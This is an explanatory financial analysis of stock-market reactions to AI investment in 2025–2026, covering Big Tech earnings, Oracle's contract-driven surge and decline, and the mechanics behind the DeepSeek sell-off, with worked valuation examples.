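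The delay has a larger effect when the company keeps buying. If it spends $100 billion every year, the costs build up like this (in billions of dollars):

| Year | Cash paid | Depreciation over five years | Depreciation over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| 6 | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

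First-year profit looks good because at least four-fifths of the cost has yet to be expensed. By the sixth year, revenue from the equipment has to cover the whole $100 billion, even though the company's spending has not increased.

Alphabet's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years, and the rest on data centres, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years. If all $51.4 billion went on technical infrastructure, and the data centres last 20 years on average, the quarter's purchases will add about $1.6 billion to costs in each later quarter, or 3 percent of what Alphabet paid. Depreciation also starts only when an asset comes into use, so a half-built data centre does not yet reduce profit.

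Nobody knows how long AI chips will stay worth running. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half years. How long the equipment actually stays useful matters more than the accounting assumption. To earn 10 percent a year on $100 billion of equipment, a company must bring in about $23 billion a year after running costs if the equipment lasts six years, $26 billion if it lasts five, and $40 billion if newer chips make it obsolete after three.

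Investors can therefore already see the cost, but they have to judge a return that will arrive over several years. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies together had $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

### October 2026

All four companies reported within nine days in October 2026. Three of them spent more cash in the quarter than they took in.

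| Company and report date | Profit per share vs consensus | Revenue vs consensus, $bn | Growth from a year earlier | Free cash flow in the quarter | Next-day move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 21 Oct | $3.83, below | 64.6, above | Advertising 26% | Negative | −7% |
| Alphabet, 28 Oct | $2.67 vs $3.00 | 127.6 vs 127.9 | Cloud 103% | −$9.1bn | −12.6% |
| Microsoft, 28 Oct | Above | Above | Azure 48% | Positive | Slightly down |
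| Amazon, 29 Oct | $1.89 vs $1.96 | 201.9 vs 202.2 | AWS 39% | Negative | −1.4% |

Alphabet's shares had their worst day since the company listed more than 20 years ago. The fall took about $500 billion off its market value, the second-largest one-day loss ever, according to the Dow Jones report *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (Morningstar, 2026). Four out of five shares in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), which attributed Alphabet's fall to weak growth and doubts about whether the AI investments would pay off. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) reported that the fall renewed worries about AI spending.

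But Alphabet had not raised its spending plan for 2026. It did repeat that spending would increase significantly in 2027, and its long-term debt had grown from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*. Part of the negative cash flow had other causes, including a European Commission fine and a stock of parts for the AI chip systems Alphabet sells.

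*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that search advertising, Alphabet's largest business, grew 12 percent, after 17 percent the quarter before, while analysts had expected 15 percent. Search revenue was $63.4 billion, about $1.7 billion below forecast. Total revenue was only $0.3 billion below forecast, so the other businesses, including cloud, must have done better than expected. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush who still recommended the shares, told Kiplinger that the search slowdown outweighed everything else in the report. Dow Jones also blamed search, because AI-written answers bring in less advertising money.

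A three-point cut in forecast growth can matter as much here as in the earlier example, where the forecast fell from 30 to 27 percent. If investors lowered their forecast for search growth from 15 to 12 percent a year for five years, they would expect search revenue in the fifth year to be 12 percent lower than before. That is close to the fall in the share price, but the match is partly coincidence. Search brings in half of Alphabet's revenue, though probably more than half of its profit, and nobody knows whether investors expected the slowdown to last five years.

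Microsoft reported on the same evening as Alphabet and beat the consensus on both revenue and profit, with Azure growing 48 percent. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than analysts had predicted, and cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. Hood said demand still exceeded supply. The shares rose about 4 percent that evening but had lost that gain by the next close, and Xinhua reported that they "edged lower".

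Amazon's shares instead recovered most of their loss during the day. They dropped roughly 7 percent on the evening of 29 October, after Amazon narrowly missed the consensus, and were still down 5.6 percent a few minutes into trading the next morning, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *亚马逊股价下跌5.6%* (2026). They closed down 1.4 percent. That was better than the market, as the S&P 500 fell 1.8 percent that day and the Nasdaq Composite index 2.9 percent, according to Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026).

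Investors could find reasons in Amazon's report both to buy and to sell. AWS had grown at its fastest rate in nearly five years, and chief executive Andy Jassy predicted growth of more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, according to 24/7 Wall St. But advertising growth and Amazon's projected profit for the holiday quarter were both below forecasts, and free cash flow over twelve months had fallen from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion.

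### Two readings of the same moves

Commentators usually explain these cases by saying that investors tolerate almost any amount of spending if they can see it turning into sales, and sell when they can't. This explanation is sensible because the profit figure shows little about recent purchases. The rival view is that a share moves for many reasons, most of them unknown, and that journalists and analysts then pick whichever part of the report fits the direction of the move.

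Meta's October 2026 report is good evidence for the rival view. At 4:17 a.m. New York time on 22 October, Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) said the results had increased confidence in the company's AI spending. By 8:56 a.m. the shares were down 3 percent, and Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, blamed the spending. Meta had published no new results in between. The shares closed down 7 percent, which Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings* attributed to worries about free cash flow.

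Kiplinger's article mentions two other possible causes. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6 percent that day as oil prices climbed. Meta also announced a new class of non-voting shares, partly to preserve chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's control and partly to help pay for its AI expansion.

Meta's profit rose or fell depending on how the tax charge a year earlier is treated. Euronews reported that profit had more than tripled, from $1.05 a share to $3.83, but the charge had lowered the earlier figure. Excluding the charge, profit fell by nearly half, from $7.25 a share. AI spending was not the only reason for the fall. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) also cites billions of dollars in legal settlements.

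Commentators also judged the market's reaction to Amazon early. On the morning of 30 October, Fitzgerald wrote that Jassy's promises had not distracted Wall Street from its disappointment, which was fair when the shares were down 5 percent or more. By the afternoon, however, Amazon had outperformed the index.

Views of Alphabet's spending reversed within about three months. In July it reported revenue of $119.8 billion, above the consensus of $117.06 billion, and Ortutay (2026), in *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom*, took the results as a sign that its AI spending was paying off so far. In October the spending was a reason for the fall in its shares, even though the 2026 plan was unchanged and cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year.

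The visible-revenue view could still be right, because reporters may explain a move badly even when investors had a good reason for it. A better test is to apply a fixed rule to every pair and see whether it picks the share that did better.

| Reports | Did better | Did worse | Did the better share have faster cloud growth? | Did it have the bigger revenue surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Alphabet | Meta | Yes | No |
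| Jan 2026 | Meta | Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Jul 2026 | Microsoft | Meta | Yes | — |
| Oct 2026 | Microsoft | Alphabet | No | Yes |

The company with faster growth in cloud revenue, the most visible revenue from AI, had the better-performing share in two of four pairs, as expected by chance. The company with the larger revenue surprise did better in two of three.

A looser rule, that a share does better when growth is speeding up in the business investors care about most, fits more of the cases. In October 2025 Google Cloud's growth was speeding up, while Meta forecast a slowdown. In January 2026 Meta forecast faster growth, and Azure's growth slowed slightly. In October 2026 Azure was growing much faster than in January, and Google search was slowing. But the rule works only if Alphabet's most important business was cloud in 2025 and search in 2026. If it was cloud in both years, the rule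 would have predicted that Alphabet's shares would easily outperform Microsoft's in October 2026.

This freedom to choose a rule can mislead when there are so few cases. Suppose someone tries ten independent rules on four pairs of shares, and each rule is no better than a coin toss. The chance that at least one rule picks the better share in all four pairs is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48 percent.

One point in favour of the search explanation is that analysts had published their 15 percent forecast before Alphabet reported, so commentators can't have invented the shortfall afterwards. The same is true of the surprise in Meta's January 2026 revenue forecast, which was 7 percent above the consensus. Both cases also fit the much larger study by Hand and colleagues, in which surprises in sales and sales guidance mattered most.

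The pairs support the visible-revenue view only weakly. Sales that beat or missed forecasts probably decided the direction of the largest moves, whether or not those sales had much to do with AI. The pairs don't support the idea that investors punish higher spending in itself, since Meta's shares rose 10 percent even though its spending increased the most. Higher spending more likely made shares fall further when results disappointed. When search slowed, Alphabet still had $924 billion of purchase commitments to meet, and investors had less reason to believe that its older business could pay for them.

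## Oracle's 36 percent rise in September 2025 and its later fall

Oracle, which sells database software to large companies, has a much smaller established business than Alphabet and has borrowed to build data centres, largely for one customer. Its shares rose 36 percent in one day in September 2025, when investors learned how much that customer and others had promised to spend. Fifteen months later the shares had lost 70 percent of their value, although Oracle's growth had sped up.

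### The report of 9 September 2025

Oracle (2025) reported revenue of $14.9 billion and adjusted profit of $1.47 a share for the quarter to the end of August, narrowly missing analysts' expectations of $15.04 billion and $1.48 (Constellation Research, *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*). The day after the report, its shares rose from about $241 to $328.33, their best day since 1992 (Semafor, *Oracle shares soar on AI contracts*, 2025). The rise added $247 billion to Oracle's market value, and no company worth more than $500 billion had ever gained over 25 percent in a day, according to Oninvest's *Oracle increased its capitalization by 36% in just one day*.

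Investors were responding to Oracle's contracted future revenue, which had jumped to $455 billion from $138 billion in the June 2025 release, and to its forecast for cloud infrastructure. Oracle expected that business's revenue to grow from $18 billion in the year to May 2026 to $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and then $144 billion in the year to May 2030. The whole company's revenue in the year to May 2025 was $57.4 billion. The forecast was far above Morningstar's expectations, according to *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?*

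Some of this was already public. On 30 June Oracle had disclosed a contract with an unnamed customer that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. The shares rose almost 9 percent during the day and closed up 4 percent (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The September forecast, which covered five years and had most of its revenue already under contract, raised the price nine times as much.

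Options bets probably explain little of the rise. Bloomberg's *Bullish Oracle Options Holders In Line for $1.5 Billion Windfall* (2025) counted almost 330,000 call contracts that gained about $1.5 billion on paper. At the usual 100 shares per contract, they covered little more than 1 percent of Oracle's shares.

### What remaining performance obligations measure

Remaining performance obligations, or RPO, is the accounting term for revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned, because it has not yet delivered the service. If a customer signs a five-year contract for $10 billion a year, RPO rises by $50 billion at once and then falls as the company delivers. RPO does not subtract the cost of delivery or discount future revenue for the delay. It also is not reduced in proportion to the risk that a customer can't pay, since accounting rules require only that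 payment be probable when the contract is signed.

In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing with the American regulator, Oracle expected to recognize about 10 percent of the $455 billion in RPO as revenue within a year, 25 percent in the two years after that and 34 percent in the following two. The remaining 31 percent, or $141 billion, would come after more than five years. About $314 billion was due within five years, while the cloud infrastructure forecasts for roughly the same period add up to $381 billion. At most 82 percent of the forecast was under contract, and the actual share was somewhat lower because RPO also includes Oracle's other products.

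Oracle signed four large contracts that quarter with three customers, which it did not name. By that evening the Wall Street Journal had identified OpenAI as a main one. Its contract was worth $300 billion over about five years from 2027 and made up most of the $317 billion increase in Oracle's contracted future revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. If so, OpenAI accounted for about two-thirds of all the revenue Oracle had under contract. The shares fell about 6 percent the next day, to about $308, judging by an example in *One of the Worst Decisions in Business History* (Phillips, 2026). Investors may have disliked the dependence on one customer, or taken profits.

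In mid-2026, the $300 billion was still known only from press reports. Cape Fear Advisors searched Oracle's filings and both companies' statements for *Oracle, Adding It Up* and found no figure for OpenAI's share of Oracle's future revenue. American companies must disclose any customer that provides 10 percent or more of past revenue, and Oracle had no such customer, but the rule does not cover future revenue.

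### What a $60 billion contract is worth

The $300 billion contract averages $60 billion a year over five years. If payments start in two years and Oracle keeps 20 percent as profit after all costs and tax, the five yearly profits of $12 billion are worth about $41 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate. A 30 percent margin would raise that to $62 billion, a quarter of the gain in Oracle's market value. Investors must have expected the business to outlast the contract or grow well beyond it.

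The formula in the first section can account for a lasting business. If investors will pay 25 times profit in five years, a business earning $12 billion a year by then will be worth $300 billion, which is equivalent to $186 billion today. The five-year wait reduces the value by less than half, so distant revenue can add a great deal to a share price at once.

The customer might also fail to pay, after the supplier has built the data centres. Assume that this would cost the supplier $100 billion in today's money, even after it had rented out what it could to others. Then

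value today = *p* × (60 × *m* × 25) ÷ 1.1⁵ − (1 − *p*) × 100

where *p* is the chance that the customer pays and *m* the profit margin. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

| Profit margin | Certain to pay | 90% chance | 80% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 140 | 116 | 92 | 68 |
| 20% | 186 | 158 | 129 | 100 |
| 25% | 233 | 200 | 166 | 133 |

At a 20 percent margin, lowering the chance of payment from 90 to 80 percent cuts the contract's value by $29 billion, or 18 percent. The value falls by a larger percentage than the chance of payment because the supplier loses expected profit and also faces a larger expected loss on the buildings and chips. Thin margins make this worse, and at 5 percent the contract is worth having only if the chance of payment is above 68 percent.

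Outsiders can't estimate either number with much confidence. Oracle publishes a combined margin for cloud and software, which fell from 63 to 59 percent in fiscal 2026, but no separate margin for cloud infrastructure. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle's managers said that margins on the newer contracts were at least as good as on earlier ones.

The $100 billion loss is also a guess. Oracle spent $84 billion on buildings and equipment in the 15 months to August 2026, though not all of it was for OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, the amount Oracle could recover would depend on finding other customers for the data centres and chips, which would be hardest if the cause was a general fall in demand for AI.

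### Faster growth and a falling price

| Report | RPO, $bn | Total revenue, $bn | Growth in cloud infrastructure revenue | Next-day move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2025 | 455 | 14.9 | 55% | +36% |
| Dec 2025 | 523 | 16.1 | 68% | about −11% |
| Mar 2026 | 553 | 17.2 | 84% | — |
| Jun 2026 | 638 | 19.2 | 93% | nearly −13% during the day |
| Sep 2026 | 664 | 19.3 | 121% | — |

In the comparisons of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, shares mostly did better when growth in the main business was speeding up. Oracle's shares fell even though its cloud infrastructure growth sped up in every report.

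In December 2025 Oracle reported that adjusted profit had risen 54 percent to $2.26 a share, including a $2.7 billion gain from selling its stake in the chip company Ampere. Oracle's September 2026 guidance implies that profit without the gain was about $1.54 a share, up roughly 5 percent. In December Oracle also raised its capital spending plan for the financial year to $50 billion. New commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others added $68 billion to RPO, which slightly reduced Oracle's dependence on OpenAI but also required it to build more.

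Oracle funded its capital spending largely by borrowing. In the year to May 2026, capital spending rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion and borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The rate on Oracle's new 30-year bonds also rose, from 5.95 percent in September 2025 to 6.70 percent in February 2026, though part of this may reflect a general rise in interest rates.

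Oracle (2026) tried to reassure investors in March by saying that customers were paying for the chips in advance, or supplying their own, under most of its new contracts. By June such arrangements covered $75 billion. That month Oracle reported a profit of $2.11 a share, above the forecast of $1.96, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle delivers strong Q4, but AI infrastructure kills free cash flow* (2026). But it also reported free cash flow of negative $23.7 billion for the year and planned to raise about $40 billion more. The shares dropped nearly 13 percent during the next day's trading, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *甲骨文日内跌幅扩大至8%，创逾三年以来新低* (2026).

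In the quarter to August, Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares. It had told investors in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026, but in November it raised about $20 billion more, about half of it debt (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak*). After a week in which its shares lost 19 percent, Oracle announced on 20 November that it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract and denied reports to the contrary, but it was still unclear whether OpenAI could pay.

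On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely higher than in September and nearly 20 percent below its internal target, according to 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026). Oracle closed at $97.52, down 9 percent and below $100 for the first time since May 2023. Shares in other AI companies also fell, partly because of a report that Nvidia would delay a regulatory filing, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

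In the example above, a ten-point drop in the chance of payment is worth $29 billion. That would have been about 3 percent of Oracle's market value at its peak, but it was almost 9 percent by December 2026 because the company was worth much less. The estimate matches the actual fall only with the assumed $100 billion loss. Without that loss, the drop would be worth $19 billion, or between 5 and 6 percent of the December value.

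Lenders had grown more doubtful too. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default for five years cost a record $388,000 a year, 自由時報 reports. If lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, a common assumption, this price implies a chance of default of about 6.5 percent a year, or 28 percent over five years. The actual chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for bearing risk.

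### Whether investors were wrong in September 2025

Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against American subprime mortgages, said on 4 December that Oracle's dependence on OpenAI might turn out to be "one of the worst decisions in business history", as Phillips reports. The main doubts date back to the contract itself. On 12 September 2025, ETCentric's *OpenAI Signs $300 Billion Cloud Computing Deal with Oracle* (2025) noted that OpenAI's revenue was only about $10 billion a year and that Oracle was relying on a few large customers. A buyer at $328 could have known that Oracle's main customer had promised to pay it about six times its own revenue each year.

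Oracle's sales have nevertheless matched its forecast so far. Cloud infrastructure revenue for the year to May 2026 was $18.1 billion against a forecast of $18 billion, although that is less than 5 percent of the five-year forecast. OpenAI's revenue had grown about fivefold by December 2026, so its yearly bill from Oracle had fallen to 1.2 times its revenue. OpenAI also has to pay other suppliers, including Microsoft, which is one of its investors. A later section compares this overlap with the 1990s.

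Oracle's profit per share rose 30 percent between the two September reports, so the fall in its share price came entirely from a lower multiple. The shares traded at 56 times annualised adjusted profit at the record close and 13 times on 4 December 2026, with each quarter's profit multiplied by four. The price also fell far below its $241 level before the September 2025 report. Investors losing faith in the new contracts could explain a return to $241, and the money spent on those contracts could explain a further fall. But Oracle's market value was about $380 billion lower than before the report, so investors must also have lowered their view of the rest of the company, or of AI contracts that the earlier price already included.

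A share price can be a fair estimate even if it later collapses. Suppose investors in September 2025 saw a 76 percent chance that Oracle would be worth $400 a share and a 24 percent chance that it would be worth $100. The weighted average is $328, which would be a fair price given those odds. We can't tell from a single fall to $100 whether the odds were right.

The size of the rise is a better check, because it uses only what investors knew then. To justify a $247 billion rise from the OpenAI contract alone, investors would have had to expect a profit margin above 25 percent and have almost no doubt about payment, which was too optimistic. But they were also valuing other contracts and a forecast of $144 billion a year in revenue. By the same method, that forecast would be worth $447 billion at a 20 percent margin if it were certain, so the rise equaled a little over half of that value.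 The share price probably already reflected some of the forecast. The reaction looks optimistic about OpenAI and left little room for borrowing costs, but it was not absurd.

Large samples are needed to tell whether investors generally overreact to such reports. Since Ball and Brown's 1968 study, researchers have more often found that prices keep drifting in the direction of an earnings surprise for some weeks, which suggests that first reactions tend to be too small. Those samples contain no jump like Oracle's at a company of its size. The share price of $97.52 is also an estimate, made before most of the evidence is in. The contract's payments run into the 2030s, and nobody has reported that OpenAI has cancelled it.

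## The DeepSeek sell-off of 27 January 2025

Most of the moves described so far followed a company's own earnings report, so investors received new information just when some of them had other reasons to trade. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on Monday 27 January 2025, a month before its next report. The fall was apparently caused by an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had been public for a week. Because there was no earnings surprise, it is easier to ask how much of the fall came from news and how much from investors' positioning.

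### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, an AI company affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 reasons through a problem before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on maths and science tests, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable chips could run it.

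Investors paid most attention to the cost. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, while Stanford University's AI Index estimated $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The comparison overstated DeepSeek's advantage because its figure left out earlier research and trial runs, and analysts later doubted its claims.

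Forecasts of Nvidia's sales assumed that AI companies would need ever more chips. If DeepSeek could build a model close to the best for so little money, those forecasts might be too high. Even a moderate revision can lower the share price a lot. In the formula from the first section, cutting expected growth from 30 to 25 percent a year for five years lowers the price by about 17 percent. A one-in-three chance that the company is worth only half as much as investors had thought has about the same effect.

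Cheaper AI might also raise demand for chips by leading people to use much more of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Brian Colello, who covers Nvidia at Morningstar, expected AI companies to keep buying all the chips they could get and left his estimate of the share's value at $130, according to *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025). Nvidia's revenue kept growing, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

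The delay before the sell-off is harder to explain. Taboga places most of the price reaction between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. By Monday DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT to lead Apple's American app store, and *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social media posts, dates the peak of mainstream attention to that day. But DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure in December, and Axios found it puzzling that professional investors would wait a week to sell (*How retail traders won the Nvidia rout on Monday*, 2025).

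Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds that often borrow to invest, were already cutting their holdings of American AI shares between 17 and 24 January, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slowed US AI bets ahead of DeepSeek emergence*. Other investors may have needed the week to judge DeepSeek's claims. Investors can also keep a share they think is too expensive while others seem likely to keep buying it. Once DeepSeek's app topped the ranking, they could be fairly sure that everyone else had heard of the company too.

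### The fall and the partial rebound

The closing moves below come from Taboga and from Hansen and Alpert.

| Company or index | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Vistra (electricity) | −28% |
| GE Vernova (power equipment) | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy (electricity) | −20.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
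| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Apple | +3.3% |

Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history and more than twice the previous record, also Nvidia's, according to The Edge Singapore. Shares in Broadcom, another designer of AI chips, were down more than 19 percent at one point, according to Fortune (2025). Power companies' shares fell because investors had been counting on data centres to buy their electricity. About 350 members of the S&P 500 still rose, according to a Goldman Sachs trading-desk note (2025).

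On Tuesday Nvidia rose 8.73 percent to $128.76, recovering about 43 percent of Monday's loss. The table shows the price from then on. The February and August figures are approximate and match the changes in market value given in the section on Nvidia's reports.

| Time | Price | Compared with 24 January |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January, close | about $142.60 | |
| 27 January, average trade | $120.95 | −15% |
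| 27 January, close | about $118.40 | −17% |
| 28 January, close | $128.76 | −10% |
| 26 February, before Nvidia's report | about $131 | −8% |
| 27 February, after the report | about $120 | −16% |
| Late August 2025 | about $180 | +26% |

Nvidia's share price fell below $100 in early April, when new American tariffs brought down the whole market, and rose above its pre-DeepSeek level in June.

### Crowded trades and forced selling

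A trade is crowded when so many investors hold the same position that they cannot all exit at the same price. Just before the fall, fund managers surveyed by Bank of America named the "Magnificent 7", a group of large technology companies including Nvidia, as one of the two most crowded trades, according to investingLive's *What are the most-crowded trades right now* (2025). The survey asks managers what they think others hold, so it measures opinion rather than actual holdings.

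Debt can turn a crowded trade into forced selling. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its investors' money, borrows another $100 million and holds $200 million of shares. Its lender allows it to hold at most twice its own capital. If all its shares fall 17 percent:

- The holdings are worth $166 million.
- After subtracting the debt, the fund's capital is $66 million, so it may hold only $132 million of shares.
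- It must sell $34 million, a fifth of what it has left.

Those sales lower the price further, which can push other indebted funds over their own limits.

But few hedge funds own only AI shares. Funds that pick individual stocks lost an average of 1.1 percent that Monday, according to *Stock hedge funds post big one-day drop in DeepSeek rout* (Mackenzie, 2025). After losing 1.1 percent of its capital, the fund in the example would have had to sell only $1.1 million of shares. Debt alone therefore forced little selling at a typical fund, although a fund concentrated in chips and power companies could have been in serious trouble.

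Funds with little debt can also come under pressure to sell. Many limit how much they could lose on a bad day, and estimate that loss from recent price swings. When a share becomes more volatile, the estimate rises, and if it exceeds the limit the fund sells, even if its managers still like the company. Mackenzie reports that hedge funds had reduced their technology holdings for three sessions in a row because the positions had become too risky.

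Accounts of who sold on the Monday differ somewhat. According to the Goldman note, institutional managers sold about $2.5 billion net, while hedge funds were "barely selling" after cutting their positions the week before by the most in six months. Mackenzie, using Goldman data from the next day, described Monday's selling as the largest in about six months. Both could be right, because a trading desk sees the orders that clients give it, while the bank's prime brokerage, which lends to hedge funds, can see their trades as they settle in its accounts, as Goldman Sachs explains in an interview about its data.

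Individual investors bought a net $562.2 million of Nvidia shares that day, the most since records began in 2014, according to Reuters' *Retail investors bought record amount of Nvidia stock in DeepSeek rout* (2025). That was a little over half a percent of the day's turnover, which Axios put at just under $100 billion, a record for Nvidia.

### Hedging by option dealers

A dealer who sells a call option buys some of the shares to protect against a rise in their price. The number of shares depends on the option's delta, which is how much the option's price changes when the share price changes by a dollar. If the delta is 0.45, the dealer holds 45 shares for each standard contract on 100 shares.

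When the share price falls, a call's delta falls too, because the option becomes less likely to pay off, so the dealer has more shares than the hedge needs. For example, an Nvidia call with a strike price of $145, ten trading days left and an implied volatility of 60 percent has a Black–Scholes delta of about 0.45 when the share costs $142 and 0.05 when it costs $118. A dealer who had sold one contract would sell 40 shares as the price fell from $142 to $118. Dealers who have sold puts also sell shares as the price drops, because a put's value rises faster the further the share falls.

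If dealers have bought more options than they have sold, they instead buy shares as the price drops, which slows the fall. The effect on 27 January therefore depended on dealers' net position in Nvidia options, which they don't publish. Small investors mostly buy calls, as the section on Nvidia's reports described, but large funds often sell them. Dealers would have needed to sell 200,000 more contracts like the one above than they bought for their hedging to make up 1 percent of the almost 800 million shares traded that day.

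Barbon, Beckmeyer and colleagues (2021) found in *Liquidity Provision to Leveraged ETFs and Equity Options Rebalancing Flows* that late in the day, this hedging and the leveraged funds described next each pushed shares further in the direction they were already moving, and that the effects faded within the next trading day.

### Daily rebalancing by leveraged funds

A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises investors a multiple of the daily return on a share or index, so it has to restore its borrowing ratio every evening. *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds* (Cheng and Madhavan, 2009) calculates how much the fund must trade to do this. Let *A* be the fund's assets at the start of the day, *L* the promised multiple and *r* the day's return on the share or index.

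- The fund starts with exposure of *L* × *A*, which the day's return changes to *L* × *A* × (1 + *r*).
- Its assets become *A* × (1 + *L* × *r*), so it needs exposure of *L* × *A* × (1 + *L* × *r*) for the next day.
- The difference, which it must buy or sell, is *A* × *L* × (*L* − 1) × *r*.

For example, a double-leveraged Nvidia fund with $5 billion of assets has $10 billion of exposure. If Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent, the exposure shrinks to $8.3 billion and the assets to $3.3 billion. To return to double leverage, the fund must cut its exposure to $6.6 billion by selling $1.7 billion.

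Funds that bet against a share trade in the same direction as leveraged funds that bet on it, so the two add to each other's effect. When the share falls, a fund betting against it gains value and must increase its bet to keep the ratio. For a fund that promises minus two times the return, *L* × (*L* − 1) is 6, compared with 2 for the double-leveraged fund, so it sells three times as much per dollar of assets.

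The $1.7 billion is less than 2 percent of Nvidia's turnover that day. It matters more if it is all traded near the end of the session, as is usual because the size of the trade depends on the closing price. If a tenth of the day's trading took place in the final minutes, the fund would have accounted for about 17 percent of trading in those minutes. But *Do leveraged ETFs really amplify late-day returns and volatility?* (Ivanov and Lenkey, 2018) found that money flowing into such funds greatly reduced their forced trading, even during severe market stress. For the fund in the example, $850 million from investors hoping for a rebound would have cancelled the sale.

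Lenkey's 2024 survey of the research concluded that the evidence did not support fears about leveraged funds' effect on closing prices. South Korea has since had a much more extreme case. In May 2026 its exchange listed sixteen leveraged funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which makes memory chips for AI. On 5 June SK Hynix fell 9.9 percent, and leveraged products around the world had to sell 4.3 trillion won of its shares, or 36 percent of a normal day's trading, according to Zhao (2026) in *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*.

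Zhao argues that speculators amplified the price moves. Anyone can calculate the leveraged funds' closing order from the formula, so speculators can trade ahead of it and then close their positions against it. Their early trades move the price, which makes the funds' order larger. By the next close, the two Korean shares gave back about 75 percent of their first-day response to overnight American news, while the comparison groups, including American shares with leveraged funds, showed no such reversal. Zhao estimates that the process raised SK Hynix's yearly volatility from 100 to 137 percent.

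### How far a dollar of selling moves a price

All these mechanisms require sales to move prices even when the sellers know nothing new. In the simplest textbook model, such sales barely move prices, because other investors see a bargain and buy. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) disputes this for the stock market as a whole. It estimates that moving a dollar from bonds into shares raises the market's total value by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. Gabaix and Koijen call this the inelastic markets hypothesis.

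The effect arises because many funds follow fixed rules. Suppose one fund owns all the shares in the market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and must keep 80 percent of its money in shares. Investors move $1.25 from a bond fund into this one. The fund tries to buy $1 of shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so it is left with $21.25 outside shares. It meets its rule again only when the price has risen enough to make its shares worth $85, which means that trying to buy $1 of shares has raised their total value by $5.

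Real markets contain investors who sell when prices rise, so Gabaix and Koijen also estimated the effect from data. They needed purchases that were not a response to market-wide news, so they took changes in large institutions' holdings, removed the part the institutions had in common, and used the changes that remained. The results were close to the simple example.

Buying moves the price of a single company's shares less than it moves the whole market, because single shares have closer substitutes. An investor who finds Ford too expensive can buy General Motors instead, but has no such replacement for the whole stock market. Gabaix and Koijen cite recent estimates that buying 1 percent of a company's shares raises the price by about 1 percent. Chaudhry (2026) puts the usual finding at about 2 percent.

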